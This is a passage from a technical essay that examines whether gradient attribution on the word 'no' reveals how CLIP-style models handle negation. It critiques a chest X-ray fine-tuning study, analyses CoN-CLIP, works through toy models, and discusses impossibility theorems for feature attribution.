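If a model uses the negation in "there are no dogs", the word "no" should lower the caption's score for a picture of a dog, so its attribution should be negative. Generic Attention Explainability and Grad-ECLIP both remove negative values.

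The details depend on when the deletion happens. In this invented example, a layer has two heads and the picture shows a dog.

| Products for "no" in the two heads | Plain average | Negatives removed in each head | Negatives removed after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 and 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.005 and 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| −0.05 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

In the first row, "no" lowers the dog picture's score, as it should. In the second, it slightly raises the score. If the method removes negative values in each head before averaging, "no" gets 0.005 in both rows. In the third row, the heads cancel out and "no" has no net effect in this layer, yet the same method gives it the highest value of the three. Removing negative values after averaging avoids that mistake, but it gives "no" a lower value for the first model, which handles the word correctly, than for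 the second, which gets the direction wrong.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to lower the scores of dog pictures more strongly when the caption contains "no". The products become more negative, and because negatives are removed, the value of "no" on those pictures can only stay the same or fall. Someone who reads low values as a sign that the model ignores negation would wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

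Zhao and colleagues removed negatives because they wanted to show only the positions that raise the score, which makes sense if the question is what made an image and a caption match. Removing them also loses little information in their tests, since COCO captions describe their own images and one would expect few words to count heavily against the match. But once negatives are removed, a negative effect looks the same as no effect. In one of their examples, the picture shows horses but no white horse, and the image map for the word "white" is blank. This could be because CLIP does not use the word or because the word lowers the score.

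Negative values are not rare. When gradient times input is computed for the parts of the final text vector, the products sum to zero, as shown earlier, so the negative products are as large in total as the positive ones. The methods built for CLIP take their gradients earlier in the encoder, where the products may not cancel exactly, but there is no reason to expect the negative ones to be small.

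### Which layers to read

By the last few layers, the vectors at positions after "no" may already contain information from it. The encoder could combine "no" and "dogs" in an early layer, and the end marker could then pick up the negation by attending to "dogs". CLIP4DM and Grad-ECLIP count only what the end marker takes directly from each position, so they would attribute this effect to "dogs".

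The end marker's vector may also pick up the information from "no" in an early layer and carry it through the later ones. Methods that start at a later layer would not capture that contribution. In both cases, "no" gets a low value even though the model uses it.

This is an inference from the formulas. None of the papers above traces negation through the encoder, though activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another, can do so. The inference is still reason enough not to rely on a late-layer value alone, especially one from the last layer. Grad-ECLIP had its lowest combined score in the table when it used only that layer, and Nam and colleagues also found that several layers worked better than the last one.

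The deletion and insertion tests cannot show which layers are best for "no", because finding the right caption depends mostly on the nouns. The best setting for "dog" and "frisbee" might be a poor one for a word that modifies another word. It would be better to report the value for several ranges of layers and check whether the conclusion holds.

Generic Attention Explainability is better suited in principle, since it follows the route from "no" through "dogs" to the end marker. But it removes negative values at every step, and its result depends on the scale of the score. CLIP's software multiplies the cosine by about 100 before returning it. Suppose that, with the plain cosine, the direct route from "no" to the end marker contributes 0.001 and the indirect route has two steps of 0.01 each, which multiply to 0.0001. The total for "no" is then 0.0011. With the multiplied score, the direct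 route contributes 0.1 and the two indirect steps become 1 each, so the total is 1.1. The value for "no" grows a thousandfold, while the value for a word with only a direct route grows a hundredfold. The share of "no" therefore increases, although the two scores rank images and captions identically.

Some methods instead take the gradient of a softmax, which turns the scores of several competing texts into probabilities. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) does this for CLIP's image encoder. The words of a caption influence only that caption's score, so using this target for them multiplies every gradient by τp(1 − p), where p is the caption's probability and τ is the scale factor. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the method does not multiply layers together, each word's share of the attribution stays the same. But the raw value of "no" can differ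 25-fold between two pictures simply because CLIP gives the caption a higher probability for one of them.

### Markers and pieces of words

Counting the end marker lowers every word's share, as in the earlier example, and the effect is far larger in Generic Attention Explainability, because R starts as the identity matrix and the end marker therefore begins with a relevance of 1 to itself. Suppose the end marker's row looks like this:

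| Start marker | "there" | "are" | "no" | "dogs" | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 1.005 |

The share of "no" among the four words is 0.004 / 0.020 = 0.20. With both markers included, it is 0.004 / 1.065, or about 0.004. Towhee drops both markers before it computes shares. Anyone who writes their own version has to decide whether to drop them, and has to report that decision.

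The result also depends on how we combine the values of a word's tokens. Suppose "no" has a value of 0.01 in the text "no pneumothorax", and the tokenizer splits "pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) into three pieces with values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If we add up the pieces, "pneumothorax" gets 0.09 and "no" has a 0.10 share of the total. If we average them, as CLIP4DM does, "pneumothorax" gets 0.03 and the share of "no" rises to 0.25. Negation words can be split too. CLIP's tokenizer turns "isn't" into "isn" and "'t", so a value for only one of these pieces leaves out part of the word.

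Prompt templates make the caption longer, which tends to lower the share of attribution that "no" receives. Nam and colleagues, for example, put "A photo depicts" before each caption.

### Low values for abstract words

Even with the best settings, a low value for "no" may have nothing to do with negation. Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to compare how much importance CLIP gives to different kinds of words. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions, scaled the values in each caption so that the highest was 1, and averaged the scaled values for each word. They then compared these averages with human ratings of concreteness, from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete).

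Concrete nouns tended to have high importance and abstract words low importance, and concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation between words (r² = 0.32). "No" does not name anything visible, so on this pattern we would expect it to get low importance whether or not the model handles negation.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether concrete words score higher merely because they are more common in the training data, and found no obvious relationship with word frequency. But CLIP's training captions are not public, so they counted words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Negation words are common in ordinary prose but, as Park and colleagues found, very rare in image captions, so the frequency check is weak evidence about "no". The concreteness result also has Grad-ECLIP's other problems, since it comes from the single-head copy of CLIP and counts words that lower the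 score as zero.

CLIP4DM shows a similar pattern without removing negatives. On Rich-HF, a set of generated images whose prompts have human labels for wrong words, it found 34% of the wrong nouns, 19% of the wrong adjectives, 13% of the wrong prepositions and 8% of the wrong numbers. Nam and colleagues attribute these differences to CLIP's known weaknesses, and they may well be right. CLIP is bad at counting, so a low value for "two" could correctly show that the model makes little use of the word. But the method would also give a low value to a word that the model uses in a way the method fails to capture.

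A value for "no" therefore needs to be compared with values for control words, measured with the same pictures and settings. Suitable controls are other short, abstract words that fit the same slot, such as "some", "the", "these" and "two". If "no" has a share of 0.05 and the controls have shares between 0.04 and 0.06, the low value is normal for such words. If the controls are all around 0.15, the low value is specific to "no" and needs explaining. The controls have to be measured directly because a concreteness rating, with an r² of only 0.32, cannot predict a particular word's share.

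## The chest X-ray study that used attribution on "no" as evidence

In a radiology report, "no pleural effusion" means there is no excess fluid around the lungs. A search tool that ignores "no" would return scans of patients who have the condition. Vu and Sheshappanavar tried to fix this by fine-tuning CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, and used gradient attribution on the negation word as one sign that they had succeeded. Their study appears to be the only published one that uses gradient attribution on an image-text model in this way. It came out in December 2025 as *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* and is listed in CVF's *Pixels to Patients* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop on medical computer vision, as *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*.

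### The data and the first fine-tuned model

The images come from Open-i, a public repository that supplied 3,996 chest X-rays with their reports. Vu and Sheshappanavar kept only frontal views, filtered for pleural effusion, and built a training set of 230 images and a test set of 70. Half the images in each set show an effusion. The 99 test prompts mix positive and negative statements, some in natural language and some in a fixed structure.

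Both fine-tuned models keep the image encoder frozen, so any change in the scores must come from the text encoder. The first, CON1 CLIP, uses CLIP's ordinary training method with batches of 32. This method suits the data poorly. Half the images show an effusion, so about 15 of the other 31 prompts in a batch describe the same finding as the image's own prompt, but the loss function still treats them as wrong.

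The training was also very short. Five epochs (passes through the data) on 230 images in batches of 32 come to at most 40 updates.

### The CoN-CLIP objective

The second model, CON2 CLIP, adapts the CoN-CLIP loss, which *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) introduced for ordinary photographs. Each training example has four parts: an image I, its true caption c, a false caption c′ that denies something in the image, and a distractor image I′ that roughly fits the false caption. For a photograph of a building at sunset, the distractor would show a building without the sunset.

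The loss is the average of three terms. In a batch of M examples, the first is

L₁ = −(1/M) Σ_i log [ exp(s(I_i, c_i)/τ) / Σ_j (exp(s(I_i, c_j)/τ) + exp(s(I_i, c′_j)/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. L₁ is small when each image matches its true caption better than all the other captions in the batch, including the negated ones. L₂ has the same form, but each true caption has to pick its image from the true and distractor images. In L₃, each distractor image has to pick its negated caption from all the captions.

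A model can reduce L₁ by giving every negated caption a low score, because in L₁ the negated captions are always wrong. L₃ works against this shortcut, since there the negated caption is the right answer. Singh and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the terms and tested them on CC-Neg, where the model has to prefer the true caption to the negated one:

| Loss terms | CC-Neg accuracy |
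|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 65.70% |
| L₁ only | 99.76% |
| L₂ only | 56.07% |
| L₁ and L₂ | 99.72% |
| L₁, L₂ and L₃ | 99.70% |

L₁ alone accounts for the whole gain, so the near-perfect accuracy is no evidence that L₃ did its job.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They classified images from eight datasets, first with prompts like "this is a photo of a dog" and then with "this is not a photo of a dog". Plain CLIP's average accuracy differed by only 0.98 percentage points, so it hardly responded to "not". For CoN-CLIP the difference was 62.03 points, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that it correctly rejects the negated class. But its average accuracy was 73.95% with ordinary prompts, so it was still about 12% with negated ones. Guessing would give about 2%, and a model that understood "not" would score even lower, because the negated prompt for the pictured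 class is the only false one. Other researchers later found that CoN-CLIP's embeddings of negated captions collapse towards a single point.

Vu and Sheshappanavar's version avoids part of this problem. Half of their images have no effusion, so a negated prompt is correct about half the time, and the model could not reduce its loss by penalizing every "no". *Omni-NegCLIP* addresses the same problem by training separately on negated captions that are true of the image. However, the X-ray study negates only one condition, so the model can treat "no" as the name of a class, "scans without effusion", and never has to learn which finding the word applies to.

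### The results and the case for them

| Model | Further training | Attribution to the negation token | Retrieval on negated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | None | 0.107 | Starting point |
| CON1 CLIP | Ordinary contrastive loss | 0.112 | Up about 10% |
| CON2 CLIP | CoN-CLIP-style loss | 0.127 | Up nearly 15% |

For each prompt, the retrieval test counts how many of the ten highest-scoring test images match it. The gains in the table also cover what the paper calls composite prompts. CheXagent often returned scans with an effusion when the prompt specified no effusion. Both fine-tuned models did slightly worse than CheXagent on positive prompts, though the drop was smaller for CON2 than for CON1.

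Vu and Sheshappanavar conclude from several measurements that training on opposite meanings helps a model understand clinical negation. The model that was worst at negated searches also had the lowest attribution on "no", its positive and negative prompts overlapped in a plot of the text vectors, and few of its attention heads affected the score. CON2 had the best retrieval, the highest attribution, the clearest separation in the plot and what they call the most organised pattern of attention heads. Any one of these measurements could be misleading, but it would be surprising if they were all misleading in the same direction. Since the image encoder never changed, the improvement in retrieval must come from the text encoder, where they also measured attribution and the other internal properties.

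This would be a good argument if each measurement tracked negation and if they were independent of one another.

### What the attribution values can support

The paper says only that the values come from "gradient-based attribution methods". It does not give the formula, the baseline, the tokens counted, or the number of prompts and images behind each value. The caption of the figure showing the values refers to "a prompt". If each value comes from one prompt and one image, a different scan could easily change the order of the models. The discussion calls CON2's attribution "more stable", but the paper reports no spread for any model.

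Attribution rises only slightly, by 0.005 from CheXagent to CON1 and by 0.020 from CheXagent to CON2. Without repeated training runs, we cannot tell whether 0.005 exceeds the variation between two runs of the same method.

It is also unclear why 0.107 should count as low. The study's prompt "No evidence of pleural effusion." has eight tokens if the tokenizer splits "pleural" and "effusion" into two pieces each, or ten with the start and end markers. If the values are shares of the total attribution, an equal share would be 0.125 or 0.100. CheXagent's "low" value is above 0.100, and CON2's "high" value is barely above 0.125. Abstract words tend to get less attribution than concrete nouns, so an average share might even be high for "no". The values for "evidence" and "of" in the same prompt would have helped to settle this, but the paper does not report any control words.

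The share of "no" could also have risen only because the other words received less attribution. It would rise from 0.107 to 0.112 if the other tokens lost 5% of their attribution, and to 0.127 if they lost 18%. Such a loss is plausible because prompts for both classes mention pleural effusion, so those words do little to tell the classes apart, and training could reduce their influence.

Finally, the paper does not report whether the scan used to compute the attribution values shows an effusion. An attribution share has no sign, so a larger share for "no" could mean that the word pushes that scan's score further in the wrong direction.

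### Whether the measurements agree

Three models can be ranked in six ways, so their rankings on two unrelated measures would match one time in six by chance. The matching rankings are therefore weak support for a link between attribution and retrieval.

The evidence could be even weaker, because the paper calls CON2 a "second fine-tuning stage" without saying whether training started from CheXagent or from CON1. If it started from CON1, the three models are successive stages of the same training run. Any quantity that changes steadily in one direction during training would then rise or fall across all three models, and would match their order for retrieval half the time.

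The sizes of the changes do not match well either. CON1 accounted for about two thirds of the total gain in retrieval but only a quarter of the rise in attribution (0.005 of 0.020). If attribution tracked how well a model handles negation, we would expect the larger rise to come with the larger gain.

The plot of text vectors uses t-SNE, which arranges vectors on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. For CheXagent, the four kinds of prompts overlapped. CON1 separated structured positives from structured negatives, but natural-language positives and negatives still overlapped. CON2 produced compact, distinct clusters, and structured and natural prompts of the same polarity were closer together. This is useful evidence that CON2's distinction between positive and negative prompts carries over to different wording.

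But the plot contains no images, so it cannot show whether the negative prompts moved towards the right scans. Sammani and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP models also keep negated and affirmative captions apart internally, yet these models still handle negation badly. Compact clusters would also appear if negated prompts collapsed towards a single point, as in CoN-CLIP. The apparent distance between clusters is weak evidence too, because t-SNE preserves such distances poorly.

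The attention-head experiment used one prompt, "No evidence of pleural effusion.", and one scan from the test set. The text encoder has 12 layers with 8 heads each. Vu and Sheshappanavar set the output of each of the 96 heads to zero in turn and recorded the change in the similarity score. They interpret a fall in the score as a sign that the head helped the model process negation.

That does not follow, because the score depends on the whole prompt. Removing a head that carries information about "pleural effusion" to the end marker would also change the score. A control is to use the prompt "Evidence of pleural effusion." with the same scan. If removing a head lowers both scores by 0.02, the head has no specific role in negation.

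The paper also interprets the head maps so flexibly that it's hard to see which pattern would have counted against CON2. CheXagent's effects were concentrated in a few heads, which the paper links to the model's poor handling of negation. CON1's effects were spread more widely, which the paper describes as more distributed processing. In CON2 the helpful heads clustered again, in the middle and late layers, and the paper counts this as deeper and more consistent processing.

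### What the retrieval result supports on its own

The retrieval test is the best evidence in the study, and it does not depend on the attribution. It ranks different images under one prompt, so a shift that affects every image equally cannot improve the result. If CON2 does return more effusion-free scans for prompts that negate effusion, it handles this kind of search better because its text encoder places those prompts better relative to the images.

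The size of the improvement is uncertain. Half of the 70 test scans fit any given prompt, so a random list of ten contains five correct scans on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. It is unclear whether "nearly 15%" means percentage points. If it does, the gain is about 1.5 more correct scans per list. The large number of prompts reduces the uncertainty only partly, because prompts with the same meaning are likely to retrieve many of the same scans. If all the negated prompts returned the same ten scans, the gain would be no larger than one standard deviation of a single random list. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Sheshappanavar's later work on negation, with Pokhrel and colleagues, reports paired confidence intervals and adds controls to test whether the answers depend on the image.

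The result also covers only one condition from one source of data, as Vu and Sheshappanavar acknowledge. It cannot show whether CON2 would handle "no pneumothorax", or a report that affirms one finding and denies another. The X-ray study cites *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025), which had already introduced a test for negation in chest X-ray models, the CXR-Align benchmark.

### What would have made the attribution informative

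Most of the missing measurements would have taken little extra work. Vu and Sheshappanavar could have computed the attribution of "no" for every negated prompt with all 70 test scans. They could have kept the sign and reported the 35 scans with an effusion separately from the 35 without, to show whether "no" affects the two groups differently. Attributions for other short words in the same prompts would have shown whether any change was specific to "no".

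They also needed a control for fine-tuning itself, such as a model trained on the same scans with the prompts randomly reassigned. If attribution on "no" rose there too, the rise would not indicate better handling of negation. Each run took only 40 updates, so they could have trained each model several times and reported the spread.

The most useful comparison would have been within a single model, between negated prompts that retrieve the right scans and those that don't. If attribution on "no" measures how well the model uses the word, it should be higher for the prompts that succeed. This would have tested the link between attribution and retrieval on dozens of prompts instead of three models.

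### Similar tests in other studies

Two studies made roughly this kind of comparison, although neither used the gradient at "no". *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) uses Shapley values, which estimate a token's contribution by averaging how much the score changes when the token joins many combinations of words and image patches. The values can be positive or negative. In one example with the false caption "There are no children", the contributions looked sensible for CLIP and three of the five other models. But CLIP chose the true caption in only 66.9% of such pairs, where guessing gives 50%, so one good example is weak evidence of how reliably it handles "no".

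*MM-SHAP* also compares the text's total share of attribution with whether the model gets each example right. The correlation was about 0.02 for most models and tasks, and at most 0.12. This shows that how much a model uses its text input can be almost unrelated to how well it uses it. It does not settle whether the value for "no" is informative, because the share covers all the words together. In the same paper, Generic Attention Explainability gave similar scores to correct words and the false words that replaced them, with no plus or minus sign to tell them apart.

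*How and where does CLIP process negation?* comes closer, because it looks at the negation word itself. It measures how much more attention each head in CLIP's text encoder gives to "no" than to the word in the same position in the affirmative caption. Only 8% of heads gave clearly more attention to "no", most of them in early layers. The pattern was about the same whether CLIP chose the right caption or the wrong one. In those heads, the correlation between the extra attention to "no" and the difference between the two captions' scores never exceeded 0.2 in either direction.

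Researchers have applied the same reasoning to other kinds of words. Zhao and colleagues compared Grad-ECLIP's image maps for phrases such as "red object" and "left object" with the object's true position. Colour words helped the map find the right object but location words made no difference, so they concluded that location words do not influence CLIP's matching. However, Grad-ECLIP removes negative values, so it could miss a word that lowers the score. *CV-Probes* (2024) reports the average share of Shapley attribution that falls on the verb across 50 examples. In radiology, *Layer-Specific Fine-Tuning for Improved Negation Handling* (2026) studies negation with activation patching instead of attribution.

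The attention result is the closest thing to a direct test of the X-ray study's assumption, and it is negative. It may not apply to gradients, though. In a dual encoder, the attention within a caption is the same for every image, so it cannot explain why a caption works with one image and fails with another. The gradient at "no" depends on the image, so it may carry information that attention lacks.

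## Whether attribution can separate a model that reads "no" from one that ignores it

Models small enough to work through by hand are a useful first test of whether the gradient at "no" carries such information, because their formulas show whether they use the word.

### Five toy models

Each toy model computes a score from three numbers, o, n and v. The first two describe the caption: o is 1 if it contains "dog" and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 if it contains "no" and 0 otherwise. Both are 1 for the caption "no dog", while n is 0 for the caption "dog". The third number, v, is 1 for a picture with a dog and −1 for a matching picture without one. The scores are not cosines, so they can lie outside the range from −1 to 1.

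| Model | Score | Dog present | Dog absent | Negation margin | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | vo | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Shifts | vo + 0.5n | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.33 |
| Erases | vo(1 − n) − 0.5n | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads | vo(1 − 2n) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Reads, with saturation | vo(1 − 2 min(1, 2n)) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The ignoring model treats "no dog" as "dog". The shifting model does too, but adds 0.5 whenever the caption contains "no". In the erasing model, "no" cancels "dog" and lowers the score by a fixed amount, so every picture scores −0.5. The reading model correctly reverses the effect of "dog". The saturated reader does the same, but the reversal is complete at n = 0.5, and raising n further has no effect.

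The last column uses gradient times input. For the reading model and a picture with a dog, the slope of the score is −2 with respect to n and −1 with respect to o. Both inputs are 1, so the attributions are −2 and −1, and "no" has a share of 2/3. The share is the same for both pictures in all five models.

The erasing model has the highest share of attribution on "no", although it cannot distinguish the two pictures. In the shifting model, "no" receives a third of the total attribution, but the model ranks the pictures exactly as the ignoring model does. So a high share doesn't show that a model uses the negation.

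A share of zero doesn't show neglect either, since the saturated reader has a share of zero and ranks the pictures correctly. In any real caption, n is either 0 or 1, and the formulas for the plain and saturated readers agree at both values, so the two models give the same score to any pairing of picture and caption. They differ only when n is between 0 and 1, which corresponds to no word, yet the plain reader's share is 0.67 and the saturated reader's is 0.

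Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable example had the same problem, and something similar could happen in CLIP's text encoder. An attention head that already gives "no" 99% of its weight can hardly give it more, so a small change at "no" may have little effect even if the word decides the result. The models that respond most strongly to "no" could then have the lowest attribution values.

### A better reader can have a lower share

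The ignoring and reading models belong to one family, s = vo(1 − kn), where k measures how strongly "no" counteracts "dog". The ignoring model has k = 0 and the reading model has k = 2. The margin is 2k − 2, so a model in this family ranks the pictures correctly when k is above 1.

| k | Share of "no" | Negation margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
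| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 6 |

The margin keeps rising as k increases, but the share peaks at k = 1, where the model scores the two pictures equally, and then falls. This is because "dog" has no net effect at k = 1 and a growing effect in the reverse direction above it. Fine-tuning that moved a model from k = 0.8 to k = 2 would correct its ranking but lower its share from 0.80 to 0.67. Someone who judged the training by the attribution on "no" would conclude that it had made the model worse.

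### Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path, which should help with saturation. On the path from an all-zero baseline, o and n both equal α, which runs from 0 to 1. In the reading model, the slope for "no" is −2vα, which averages −v, and the slope for "dog" is v(1 − 2α), which averages 0.

For the saturated reader, the slope is −4vα for "no" and v(1 − 4α) for "dog" while α is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the slopes are 0 and −v. Averaging the slopes over the whole path gives each word −0.5v. These attributions add up to −v, the model's score, as completeness requires.

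| Model | Attribution of "dog" | Attribution of "no" | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | v | 0 | 0 |
| Shifts | v | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Erases | 0.5v | −0.5v − 0.5 | 0.67 with a dog, 0 without |
| Reads | 0 | −v | 1 |
| Reads, with saturation | −0.5v | −0.5v | 0.50 |

The saturated reader no longer looks like the ignoring model, and the plain reader now has the highest share. But on the picture with a dog, the erasing model still scores higher than the saturated reader. Averaging over both pictures would lower the erasing model's share to 0.33, and a cut-off of 0.4 would then sort all five models correctly. However, that result depends on the arbitrary constant of 0.5 in the shifting model. If the constant were 2, "no" would have a share of 0.67 and the margin would still be −2.

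Integrated gradients can also produce false zeros. In the model that reads "no", "dog" gets an attribution of 0 because the positive and negative slopes along the path happen to cancel. Yet without that word, the score would be 0 for every picture.

### Getting from attributions to the margin

The sign of the attribution shows whether "no" raises or lowers the score, which the share doesn't show. With gradient times input, "no" gets −2 in the reading model when the picture has a dog and +2 when it doesn't. Both signs are right, since "no" should lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. But if half the pictures contain a dog, the signed values average to zero. The shifting model gives "no" 0.5 on every picture, so it appears to use the word more than the reading model does.

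In trained models, a word's attribution can also change sign with context. In one review sentence from *Explaining Explanations* (2020), "nonprofessional" has a negative effect by itself but a positive attribution overall because the surrounding words outweigh it. For negation, the remedy is to average attributions separately for pictures with and without the object, then subtract one average from the other.

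With integrated gradients, that difference has an exact relation to the negation margin. Completeness holds for each picture separately, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

M = Σ_t [IG_t(I without X) − IG_t(I with X)] + [s(I without X, E′) − s(I with X, E′)]

where E′ is the baseline text. The sum runs over every token, and the last bracket is the difference that the two pictures would show for the baseline alone. In the toy models the all-zero baseline scores 0 for both pictures, so only the tokens matter.

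| Model | Difference for "no" | Difference for "dog" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Shifts | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Erases | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reads, with saturation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The erasing model and the saturated reader have the same difference for "no", but only the saturated reader ranks the pictures correctly. We can't tell the two models apart without the value for "dog".

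With the caption "dog" as the baseline, all the attribution goes to "no", and the differences become 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. The baseline contributes −2 in every row, because "dog" fits the picture with a dog better. Leaving out this contribution would make the erasing model appear to read "no" correctly. The baseline usually contributes something in CLIP too, because CLIP usually gives two pictures different scores even for an empty text.

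The formula requires both pictures, and once we have both, two scores are enough to compute the margin without gradients. The attributions add a breakdown of the margin by word.

### Trained models that behave like the toys

Plain CLIP is close to a model that ignores "no". Alhamoud and colleagues embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings for each object, and the two groups overlapped in a plot of CLIP's vectors. A text-only sentence encoder separated them, with one axis for the object and another for the negation.

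Simple text classifiers come close to the shifting model. Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, analysed several of them in the limit of very wide layers. With basic self-attention, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of token scores, each learned from how often that token appears with each label. A negation word therefore adds its own negative score instead of reversing the polarity of a negative phrase, so "not bad" scores as more negative than "bad". CLIP's text encoder has many layers and can combine words in ways this classifier cannot, but the classifier shows how a negation word can have a clear, consistent effect that isn't negation.

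Language models show what a k around 1 might look like. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding the negation shifted the models' preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of cases, but shifted it enough for that answer to win in only 45% to 58%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%. An attribution that measured the effect of "not" perfectly would therefore have the right sign on nearly every prompt, even though the model would get about half of them wrong.

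CoN-CLIP is the best real example of the erasing model, because its negated captions gather near a single point. Alhamoud and colleagues found that its affirmative captions stay apart from each other, but captions that affirm one thing and deny another, such as "flowers but not cats", also move towards a single point. If the collapse were total, "no dogs" and "no cars" would have the same vector and retrieve the same images.

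Sammani and colleagues measured how much this hurts retrieval. Their SimpleNeg test has 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", and 25,000 photographs. As in their NegBench test, a multimodal language model judged the top photograph for each query. CoN-CLIP succeeded on 30.7% of the queries and plain CLIP on 44.9%, a gap far too large to be chance with 900 queries.

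On NegBench, however, CoN-CLIP scored slightly higher with the same judge, at 41.6% against 40.3%. The scores with a smaller judge model were similar, at 40.8% against 39.4%. In the larger judge's ratings, the two models' top photographs fitted the scene equally often, so CoN-CLIP's small gain came entirely from avoiding the denied object.

The wording of the queries may explain the difference. Alhamoud and colleagues think that CoN-CLIP overfitted to a single caption template. The model's training captions, which Singh and colleagues generated with a language model, include "Festive banner with an inscription, but not with flags", and SimpleNeg's example has the same "but no" form. NegBench's captions vary more and include "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight." No experiment has isolated this cause. If the explanation is right, the same model erases the content of some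 negated captions and handles others slightly better than CLIP does, so an attribution averaged over both kinds of caption would not accurately describe how the model treats either kind.

Nobody appears to have published gradient attributions for CoN-CLIP. The toy model suggests that "no" would have a large share in captions that collapse, because changing the noun there makes little difference. In the chest X-ray study, *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging*, the model with the highest attribution was trained with a CoN-CLIP-style loss, but partial erasure would also raise that value. The study's retrieval gain is some evidence against complete erasure, and the attribution cannot add to it.

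### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem seen in the toy models is general for a large class of methods, those that are both complete (in the sense used earlier) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

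The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution of a feature and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves as that feature varies near its current value. For example, the output might stay constant (A) or rise (B). Let P_A be the lowest probability, over all models that fit A, that the person answers A, and define P_B in the same way. Then for any rule that turns attributions into answers,

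P_A + P_B ≤ 1

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof relies on two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that follow either description inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, meet the second assumption.

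The case of a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the feature's current value be 1 and its baseline 0. By completeness, its attribution is f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model is flat near 1 and another rises steeply there, with f(1) = 1 for both. Away from 1, each function can take any shape, so both can have f(0) = 1, which makes both attributions 0, or f(0) = 0, which makes both attributions 1. The attribution depends on the baseline's output and not on the slope near 1, so it cannot separate the two models. With more features, the proof uses models that depend only on the feature in question, and linearity reduces them to this case.

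It is debatable how far this guarantee applies to "no" in CLIP, because it covers the worst model in the class, and training may rarely or never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with two results. In a very simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, none containing text. They then tested whether attributions could identify features that affect the output or the direction in which to change them. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

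The theorem's other limit is that it covers continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a minimal pair has only two, "no" and "some". If "some" is also the baseline, the attribution of "no" is the difference between the two scores, so no inference is needed. The theorem doesn't rule out this use because the question is then about the baseline itself. It does apply when someone computes integrated gradients from padding or zeros and uses them to infer what happens when "no" changes.

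Gradient times input falls outside the theorem because it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient passes the test perfectly for small enough changes. But replacing one word with another is not a small change, and the plain gradient can then fail, as the saturated reader shows.

They recommend querying the model directly. In their worked example, detecting whether ten features affect the output takes about 20,000 evaluations to reach 90% sensitivity with no false alarms. Negation is much easier to test because we know which word to change and which pictures to compare.

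*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are several equally good models that rely on the features to different degrees. Suppose that in some training set "no" always comes with "evidence of" and the positive prompts contain neither. Two training runs could then reach the same accuracy, one relying mostly on "no" and the other on "evidence". If "no" gets a higher attribution in one separately trained model than in another, the increase could be due only to this kind of difference.

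### Tests with planted cues

Researchers test attribution on trained models by planting a cue in the training data, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the attribution identifies the cue. Sarpong and Commey point out that this provides a controlled ground truth, which human annotations of the important words cannot provide.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) took two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They made each dataset 20% larger by adding examples in which invented tokens determined the label, then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. On test examples where only the invented tokens predicted the label, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without the tokens got 50%. The models trained with the tokens must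 therefore have been using them.

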